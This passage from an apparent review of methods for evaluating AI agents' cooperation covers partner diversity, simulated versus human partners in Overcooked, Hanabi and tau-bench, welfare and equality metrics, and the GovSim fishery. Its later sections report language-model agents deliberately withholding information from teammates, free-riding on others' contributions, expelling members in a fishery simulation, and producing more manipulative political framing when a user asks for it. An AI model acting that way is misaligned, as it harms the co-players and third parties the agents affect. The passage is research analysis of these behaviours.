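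The contest had too few settings to separate these skills cleanly. For example, haggling is the only setting without the persuasion label, so the settings with that label may seem harder partly because haggling is easier for other reasons.

Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may therefore reflect entrants tuning their agents to the scenarios they could see, known as overfitting, more than a limit on what language models can do. They also note that the model sometimes produced irrelevant text, and that 14 text-only scenarios cover a small part of the situations in which agents might cooperate.

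The top five agents and the baseline then played one another. The agent that had ranked first with the testers' bots came last of the six by Elo, a rating system from chess, and fourth under three voting rules. The agent that had ranked fourth by Elo won. The original differences were small, so some of the change in order may be chance, but it fits the earlier finding that a ranking can change with the co-players.

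### Tests with current models

Several tests from 2026 use models much stronger than Gemma 2. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 19 models in 25,960 runs with language-model partners. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 76.6 at its default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning effort.

Every model passed most of the baseline tasks, but scores fell by 20.2 to 46.6 points once a teammate created a problem. A test with only reliable teammates would not have shown this drop. Each model scored about the same on public and held-out tasks, whereas Concordia entrants reported a drop. That is a good sign, although the held-out set will matter more once developers have had time to tune their agents to the public tasks.

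Strong models can also fail at very simple coordination. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used minimal games, each designed to isolate one difficulty, because it is hard to tell why a pair failed in a game as complicated as Hanabi. Frontier agents often misunderstood the coordination problem and reasoned poorly about what their partners believed. Some names or labels stand out more than others, which gave the agents an extra way to coordinate, but they made little use of it.

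This seems to conflict with the success of the coding agents described earlier, which beat specialised methods in Overcooked V2 and Yokai. The software around the model may explain part of the difference. Hayler and colleagues used simple, general-purpose software because independent developers are unlikely to share anything more specialised.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) deals with the opposite problem, that an agent in a complicated world may fail for reasons unrelated to its partners. It places teams in a large world where they must gather materials and craft tools over a long period. The agents receive the rules in advance, and the benchmark compares their results with those of trained agents and a human team. It tests 13 models, in teams of copies of the same model and in teams of different models.

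### Choosing the partners

The easiest unfamiliar partners to produce are agents from separate runs of the same training program. Testing with them could make coordination look easier than it is, because in practice developers would each write their own program. To check this, Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each version in Yokai and discarded the 11 versions whose agents did poorly even with their own training partners.

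Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Separate runs therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for separate developers for other-play. The result covers one game and one method, and all the agents followed the same recipe, so they varied much less than the agents one would meet in public use.

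The number of partners also matters. In one version, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the others. At least one of them was in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so a few poor partners can lower a method's average. Wolski and colleagues also found that scores tend to cluster at several levels, which a test with two or three partners could easily miss.

Testers can get more variety by making the test partners differently from the training partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) supplies training partners that learned their behaviour and test partners that follow hand-written rules, so an agent cannot pass simply because the test partners resemble the ones it trained with. The benchmark also scores new partners and new layouts separately, so testers can see which caused a failure.

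Another approach is to create partners by prompting a language model to behave in different ways. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini agreeable, extraverted and neurotic personalities, which made it more inclined to hand things over, take the initiative or wait, respectively. The paper's new training method beat one older method in all 18 combinations of personality, layout and team size, but beat another in only 13. A test with only one personality or layout might have ranked the new method below the second older one. The partners all ran on the same small model, so they probably shared many of its abilities and blind spots.

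Using partner models from several companies would help. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers play competitive games in much the same way but differ in how they cooperate. Partners from one provider may therefore be adequate for testing an agent in an auction but misleading for a joint venture. The newest models in that study completed only one trial in each condition, so the figures for individual models are imprecise. Willis and colleagues also found large differences in total welfare between three models when each played with copies of itself.

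Simulating a large population of language-model agents takes a lot of computation if every agent queries its model at every step. Willis and colleagues avoided this by having each model write out a strategy once, which let them simulate hundreds of agents. These agents can respond only in ways the model wrote into their strategies, so they are poor substitutes for partners that can discuss a problem or revise their strategies.

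All of these populations leave out people. In the game of alliances and conquest used in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people were significantly less reliable partners than language models and accepted fewer deals without making a counteroffer (56.3%, compared with 67.6%). Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments show how much leaving people out can matter. A bot trained by self-play scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, but averaged 9.15 with members of a board game club.

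## Can artificial partners stand in for people?

Artificial partners are useful for comparing many agents quickly, but they don't reliably predict how well an agent will do with people or whether people will want to work with it. In recent tests of customer-service agents, success rates with simulated customers were up to 14 percentage points too high overall in one study and 31 points too low on the hardest tasks in another.

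Testers use artificial partners because people are slow and expensive to test with. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which tested Hanabi agents with human players, reports difficulty recruiting enough well-meaning people and organising anonymous matches. People also learn as they play, so each person can be tested as a beginner only once, whereas a program can be reset to the same starting point thousands of times.

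How closely a stand-in must match people depends on what the tester wants to know. To choose between two agents, the tester needs a stand-in that produces the same ranking as tests with people, so one that added ten points to every agent's score would still work. To find an agent's faults, the tester needs a stand-in that provokes the same failures as people do. To predict how many customers will get their refund, the tester needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

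### Cooking with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested agents with both artificial and human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks try to serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both earn the same reward.

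Agents trained by self-play had already beaten experts at games such as go, but in those games a human mistake helps the agent. In a small competitive example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

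The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, split the recordings in half, and trained a model on each half to imitate human play. They used one model as a training partner for a new agent and the other, the "proxy human", as a test partner. Agents trained only with other agents did very well with agents like themselves and far worse with the proxy human. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the proxy human.

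Then 60 people took the proxy's place, each playing all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. The proxy results had therefore pointed to the best type of agent but overstated its advantage.

Carroll and colleagues think the gap shrank because people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agents kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when their partner was standing in it. People could learn to keep out of the way, but the proxy could not learn during a game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) cites people's ability to adapt as a reason for testing its Overcooked agents with 25 people.

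Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a good partner without any recordings of people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and keep three versions of each: untrained, about half-trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to do well with every one of them.

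The partners from separate training runs have different habits, and those from earlier versions are less skilled. Without the earlier versions, the new agent's average with a model of a human player fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with changing partners. After every two games, the players said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to every alternative, although its lead over an agent trained with a human model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). It had also come first in tests with artificial partners.

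Varied training partners do not cover all the ways people play. The 96 partners differed in habits and skill, but all had trained for the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes in which a human player wanted to make only tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

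### Good scores with an unpopular partner

In Strouse and colleagues' study, people clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model to an agent from a group trained together, although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. The preference reflects both what the pair achieved, which the score measures, and what it was like to work with that partner.

The difference was starker in the card game Hanabi. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. The agents were an other-play agent, trained to work with strangers by the method described earlier, and SmartBot, which followed hand-written rules. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to like it more.

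Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). With so few people, this does not prove that the agents were equally good, but players clearly preferred SmartBot, favouring it on all seven questions about qualities such as trust, understanding and reliability. Three people reached 24 of the 25 possible points with the other-play agent, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and only 35 with SmartBot.

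Experienced players disliked the other-play agent most. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Siu and colleagues point out that human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, unlike the partners that other-play assumes.

A joint score can also hide which partner adapted. If a person learns to work around an agent that doesn't adapt, the score improves and the agent gets part of the credit. This matters little if the person has to use the agent, but a person who has a choice may stop using it.

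*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, tested whether any measurement made without people could predict people's opinions of AI teammates. In the study, 241 people played four Hanabi games with each of two agents drawn from a set of eight. The researchers left out the first game with each agent and added up each player's answers to six questions about teamwork.

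The correlation between the team's score and this teamwork rating was 0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out a bot that moved at random reduced it to 0.20, so scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other kinds of agent, a common substitute for testing with people, had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ratings, too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison covers only seven agents, so it is weak evidence about agents in general, but it does not support the assumption that an agent that works well with many bots will work well with people.

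Some learned agents were among the most popular in the 2025 results, so people do not simply prefer agents with hand-written rules. SmartBot and the other-play agent received comparable ratings, unlike in 2021. The 2021 players were mostly experienced, which may explain why they disliked the other-play agent so strongly.

Obvious blunders seem to have annoyed people. Players could click a button to mark a move as questionable. Of the clicks that followed a card played by an agent, 43% came after the agent played a card it should have known was unplayable. Such moves were rare when agents played with each other.

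Ratings are hard to compare when every study uses its own questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents standard questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, developed with data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

### Language models as customers

Testers now often use a language model to simulate an agent's human partner. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, software engineering and medical diagnosis among the fields that use such simulators.

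A well-known example is τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. One model receives written instructions to play a customer who wants, say, to return an air purifier. The agent being tested must follow the company's policies while it talks to this customer and looks up or changes records in the company's database. It passes if the database ends up in the expected state and the customer has received the required information. In a successor, τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also act on the environment it shares with the agent.

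Xuan and colleagues place τ-bench among tests of how agents deal with incomplete or changing instructions. The simulated customer's behavior matters a great deal in such a test, because a customer who explains everything at the start leaves the agent little to find out.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, keeping the tasks, grading and agent (GPT-5.2) the same. Three different people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

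The transcripts suggest why. In the air purifier task, the person gave only a name and postcode when asked, and later could not say which order was right. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in complete sentences and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They were also more likely to complain when something went wrong.

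To compare a simulator's habits with people's, Zhou and colleagues used this formula for each habit:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48. The researchers averaged similarity scores like this with measures of how well each simulator matched people's success rates and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, and separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

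### Errors in both directions

Simulated customers do not always make a test easier. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer, while GPT-4o remained the agent. The table gives the main results from both studies, but includes only the American participants from the second.

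| Agent and tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all 165 tasks | up to 77.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o, hardest retail tasks | 0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o, moderate retail tasks | 60% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o, average over six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The last row looks reassuring only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore measured the average size of the error at each level, ignoring its direction:

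error = Σ_i w_i · |h_i − s_i|

Here h_i and s_i are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at level i, and w_i is that level's share of the human conversations. For American participants, the error was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the two averages.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how those tasks were chosen. A task counted as hardest if the agent failed it five times out of five. An agent that passes a task one time in five would still fail all five attempts about a third of the time, so some of these tasks would have looked easier on a second try with the same simulator. This selection effect cannot explain the fall from 60% to 39% on moderate tasks. The agent passed 68% of all retail tasks with this simulator, so a second try would more likely have raised the moderate tasks' score than lowered it.

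The simulator's error also depended on who the customer was. Among Americans, it averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks from the first group and 39.4% from the second, and its success rate was only 33.4% for those in the second group aged 55 and over. A test with one simulated customer would not have shown these differences.

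Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of failures and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might neglect how it handles customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

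Changing the simulator can affect scores as much as changing the agent. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on the retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Scores for two agents are therefore hard to compare unless both were tested with the same simulated customer.

### Can better simulators solve this?

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators and found that more capable models did not reliably behave more like human customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored higher than GPT-5. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did no better. Agents succeeded less often with these four than with people, apparently because the four models were bad at following the instructions for their role. Models released since the study may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with people to find out.

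Telling simulators to behave more like people has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some of the worst-served groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite and held back more information, as intended, but it also expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

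Simulators are no more dependable as judges than as partners. Zhou and colleagues had both people and models rate the agent after each conversation. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%.

The automatic pass mark did not match people's opinions either. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it passed. People are not necessarily right, since a customer may leave happy without knowing that the agent changed the wrong record. Other researchers have also found faults in τ-bench's tasks and grading. Either way, the pass mark measures something different from customer satisfaction.

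### When people are needed

Neither customer-service study tested whether agents rank the same with simulated customers as with people, because each had people talk to only one agent. The Overcooked experiments did compare several agents with both kinds of partner, and the agent that did best with artificial partners also did best with people. This is encouraging for early comparisons, but it may not carry over to customer service, because the kitchen game involves no conversation. If simulated customers volunteer everything, an agent that is good at asking questions could lose its advantage.

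A simulator is enough for finding crude faults, checking that an update has not broken anything and narrowing a long list of candidates. Strouse and colleagues, for example, used artificial partners to decide which agents to test with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend that testers use simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field, and report whether the ranking stays the same. If several simulators agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model, but the simulators may all be too cooperative in the same way.

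Testers need people to support claims about how often an agent will succeed with real users, whether it serves different groups equally well, or whether people will trust it and want to use it again. If an agent acts for a particular person, that person is the best judge. Project Swap, an experiment with a market of agents, compared the agents' choices with their owners' rankings.

Even tests with people use stand-ins of a kind. The participants in both customer-service studies played a role from written instructions and had no order of their own to return. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had not played their role well enough. In a trial, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 conversations a researcher had judged acceptable. Real customers, who have money at stake and no instructions to follow, may be harder to serve than the people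 in these studies.

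## How can cooperation and effectiveness be measured together?

To measure cooperation and effectiveness together, testers must report what each party gains, because a single score doesn't show how the gains are divided. An agent can serve its principal well by harming others, be fair but achieve little, or be so generous that others exploit it. Testers also need to know whether an agent that fails to cooperate is unable or unwilling to, since the two problems have different remedies.

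These problems arise in mixed-motive settings. When all agents share the same reward, an agent's own return also measures how well the whole group did. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define cooperative social intelligence as the ability to get the best performance where other agents share the same rewards.

### Four agents, four rankings

Suppose that agents A, B, C and D each negotiate with the same partner over a deal worth up to 100 units. If R₁ is the agent's own gain and R₂ to Rₙ are the gains of the other parties, these are the simplest measures:

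own return = R₁

total welfare = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

worst-off party's gain = min(R₁, …, Rₙ)

product of gains = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

| Agent | Own gain | Partner's gain | Total welfare | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 700 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 2,025 |
| C | 20 | 75 | 95 | 20 | 1,500 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 900 |

The four agents rank A, B, D, C by their own gain; C, B, A, D by total welfare; B, D, C, A by the smaller of the two partners' gains; and B, C, D, A by the product of those gains. A is effective at its partner's expense, while C creates the most value but gives most of it away. D is perfectly fair but leaves 40 units unclaimed.

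Only D is worse for both parties than another agent. B gets each party 15 units more than D does. A tester can therefore reject D without deciding whose gains matter more, but must decide that to choose among A, B and C.

Total welfare also needs a scale, because 90 units is a good result if 100 were available and a poor one if 1,000 were. Willis and colleagues rescale it so that 0 is the lowest total the rules allow and 1 is the highest:

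efficiency = (W − W_min) / (W_max − W_min)

Counting cooperative moves is no substitute for this, because a group can cooperate more than it needs to. In one of their games, everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group pays to prevent a disaster, and anyone who doesn't pay keeps 1 extra point. In a group of four, the total is 10 if two players pay but 8 if all four do. The lowest possible total is 3, when only one player pays and the disaster isn't prevented. A group that cooperates 100% of the time therefore has an efficiency of (8 − 3)/(10 − 3), or about 0.71. Groups of models instructed to be altruistic or prosocial over-cooperated in this way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) allows for such cases by giving each tendency an "ideal band", so a model can fail by having too much or too little of it.

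The game limits how much cooperation can achieve. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes the price of anarchy, the ratio of the welfare available through perfect coordination to the welfare self-interested agents get at a Nash equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the ratio is 6/2 = 3. It describes the game rather than any agent, but a tester can use it to see how much agents could gain by cooperating.

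### What happens to the others

The partner's gain of 10 units from A looks bad, but it could be an improvement on what the partner would otherwise have had. To find out, testers can compare the co-players' returns with and without the agent:

effect on co-players = average co-player return with the agent − average co-player return without it

"Without it" could mean that testers leave the agent's place empty or that they fill it with a reference agent. In a fishing game, an empty place leaves more fish for everyone else, so even a considerate agent will seem to do harm. With a reference agent, the result depends on which one testers pick. If the partner in the example would get 25 units from a typical agent, A does harm and the other three help. If the partner would get 40, D does harm too.

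In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues found that the bots received higher returns, on average, alongside agents that had shared their rewards in training. The exceptions were the cooking and chemistry worlds, where these agents made poor partners despite having shared rewards, because they had not learned the work.

Equality needs a measure of its own. The usual one is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

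equality = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2n · Σ_i R_i)

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of parties, counting each pair twice. B and D both score 1, C scores 0.71 and A scores 0.63, so the equality score cannot distinguish B's good deal from D's poor one.

Leibo and colleagues applied this formula to the m bots in a scenario. When only one bot gets anything, the formula gives an equality of 1/m, not 0 as they write. If that bot gets r, the fraction is 2(m − 1)r / 2mr, or (m − 1)/m, and subtracting it from 1 leaves 1/m. The lowest possible score is 0.5 with two bots and 0.25 with four, so scores from groups of different sizes cannot be compared without correcting for this. The Melting Pot version also replaces negative returns with 0, so a bot that loses 50 points counts the same as one that gets nothing.

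### Is one party's unit worth as much as another's?

Adding gains assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone. That is doubtful when, for example, a large company negotiates with someone who is short of money. Suppose each of the partner's units is worth half as much as one of the agent's. The totals become 75 for A, 67.5 for B, 57.5 for C and 45 for D, so A moves from third place to first and C from first to third. The ranking by the smaller of the two gains also changes.

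The product of gains avoids this problem, because halving the partner's gains halves every product and doesn't change their order. It comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, which measures each party's gain from what they would have had without a deal. But the order depends on that starting point. If the agent's principal could have had 15 units without a deal, the products become 550 for A, 1,350 for B, 375 for C and 450 for D, and C falls from second place to last. Testers also have to treat losses separately, since two negative gains multiply to a positive number.

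Smith and colleagues avoided weighing one party's welfare against another's when they designed the Concordia contest. They built settings in which they already knew which behaviour was cooperative, and their protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players who act cooperatively together. This works only if testers can sort behaviour into cooperative and uncooperative beforehand. In an open-ended negotiation, the parties may disagree about which behaviour is cooperative.

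### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test to report cooperation and effectiveness separately, to study how language models share a resource. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Two other versions, about grazing and pollution, use the same mathematics.

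Piatti and colleagues argue that no single number can describe the state of a group of agents sharing a resource. They report how many of the 12 months the resource survives, the share of runs that last all 12, each agent's total catch, how equal those catches are, and how often agents take more than is sustainable. They also report efficiency, the group's catch as a share of the 600 tons it could have taken over the year.

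No single one of these measures is enough. Five agents who each catch 1 ton a month keep the lake full and share equally, but they take only 60 tons in a year, compared with 100 tons if they empty the lake in the first month. They score perfectly on survival and equality but are less efficient than a group that destroys the fishery. The table compares this cautious group with three of the tested models, with results averaged over all three versions of the game.

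| Group | Months survived | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 16.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.9 | 48.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| Imaginary group, 1 ton each a month | 12 | 10% | 100% |

Llama-3-70B agents destroyed the resource immediately but shared the proceeds almost as evenly as the best group. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, with 53.3% of runs lasting the full year. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3% and equality fell from 94.4% to 71.7%. The earlier runs, with only like-minded agents, had not tested how easily one selfish agent could exploit the others.

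These models are now old, but later tests have applied the same idea to different simulated societies. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to the resource, and it studies groups with unequal power instead. Equality is harder to interpret in these groups, because an equal catch may be unfair if some agents have greater needs or responsibilities.

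*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares agents that share an energy reserve with two calculated benchmarks. One shows whether a single planner with the same choices as the agents could sustain the reserve, and the other shows how self-interested users would behave. If the planner succeeds and the agents fail, success was possible under the rules.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets the agents make their own laws. Five agents fish, propose laws written as short computer programs, and vote on them. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. In the hardest version, the lake eventually supports a catch of only 28 units a round, while the five agents need 35. The main score is the share of runs that last 12 rounds without anyone starving.

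That score was 2.5% at first. It rose to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs) when the models could reason at length before acting, and also when they could not but the community started with savings of 100 units. All 11 successes with extended reasoning involved expelling members, whereas 10 of the 11 with savings kept all five members. The main score is the same in both cases because it counts starvation, but not expulsion, as a failure, so Rehm also reports how many members remained.

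### Unable or unwilling?

An agent that does not help its partner may not know how, or it may know how but not do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. An ordinary score mixes the two, so it does not show why the agent didn't help.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated cooperation from effectiveness in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by taking over part of the agent's job. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information that start out spread among the agents. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy, but only the agent that completes the task earns money. All ten agents have instructions to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that asks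 for everything it needs and sends everything others request completes about 204 tasks.

The researchers then ran two more versions. In one, software makes all the requests, so the models have to share what they hold and submit finished tasks. In the other, software answers all the requests honestly, so the models only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the program's total.

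| Model | Ordinary game | Software makes the requests | Software does the sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored low in the ordinary game, but for different reasons. When sharing was automatic, o3 completed almost everything, so it could clearly do the work but had difficulty sharing. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at requesting information or submitting tasks.

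Yadav and colleagues interpret a low score with automatic requests as evidence that agents withhold information or send it late. But in the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and completed three times as many tasks as it did when software made the requests. The automatic requests seem to have changed its behaviour, perhaps because there were so many of them, and not just revealed an existing reluctance to share. The models' written reasoning does support the case for unwillingness. The researchers found explicit decisions to withhold information in the weaker groups, though they caution that models may produce such reasoning to justify a choice rather than to make it.

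Trying different remedies is another way to check whether an agent is unwilling to share or unable to do the task. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, while step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that struggled with the task. An agent that improves as soon as it gets a bonus for sharing was already able to share.

Testers can also give the same model opposite instructions, as Willis and colleagues did by asking for "collective" and "selfish" strategies. In groups of 64 sharing a renewable resource, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only half of the available welfare even when every strategy came from a collective instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well under the same conditions. Gemini presumably lacked skill rather than motive, since it had been asked for collective strategies.

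Willingness also depends on how the user asks. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) tested seven models on ten local political disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. The test was static, with no co-players, but it measured how fairly the models treated people outside the conversation. When the user asked for open advocacy, Claude Haiku scored 1.0 for manipulation on a scale from 1 to 5. The score rose to 2.6 when the user asked for sharper framing and less space for objections. When the user asked outright for a false impression of consensus, the model refused or redirected every request and scored 1.0 again.

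Claude Haiku would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the blatant request. Shah and colleagues therefore record refusals separately, because an agent that refuses does no harm but may not help either. Their test is a small pilot scored mainly by another Claude model, although a second judge mostly agreed.

### Does better reasoning help?

Early studies found that reasoning made models less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game, in which four players choose whether to contribute to a pool that is doubled and divided equally among them. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 in 20. The drop was much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 trials without extended thinking and 93 with it.

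Over ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 agents averaged 740. But in mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by relying on the GPT-4o agents' contributions. A tester would therefore choose o1 if they looked only at returns within a mixed group, but GPT-4o if they compared whole groups.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that reasoning models contributed less. Each of seven agents received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and a group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. The older, non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6.

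Their results also show that contributing more does not always leave a group better off. Agents had another 20 tokens for rewards and punishments, so each would end a round with 40 if nobody contributed or punished. Agents using o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting contributed 12.6 tokens on average but ended with only 37.0. Without punishment, the same contributions would have left them with about 47.5 on average. Punishing someone cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and the agents lost more this way than they gained by contributing.

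More recent work suggests that instructions and incentives matter more than whether a model reasons. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In single games, the modern models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. Defecting arguably succeeds at the task the models were given, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act for a principal who also cared about others.

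The same models cooperated much more when cooperating could pay. Tewolde and colleagues measured average gains on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| What the researchers added | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 |
| Information about a new partner's past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator who can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 |
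| Binding contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

The average score with contracts was good, but scores differed between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, because contracts can transfer points from one player to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56 and was sometimes too generous.

Other results fit this explanation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) used repeated games, in which a partner can retaliate, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models, including Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.2, tended to adjust more to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models. This adjustment would lower their cooperation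 rate with defectors and raise it with reliable partners, so an average over both would hide both effects.

A cooperation rate can also depend on details of the set-up unrelated to motives. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80, while Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated. A single cooperation rate for GPT-OSS-20B would be meaningless without the length of the history.

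Stronger reasoning helps an agent find what serves its assigned goal, so it can raise or lower cooperation depending on the situation. In a single prisoner's dilemma played for points, defection serves the goal, but with an enforceable contract, cooperation often does. In Rehm's fishery, expelling a neighbour served it.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

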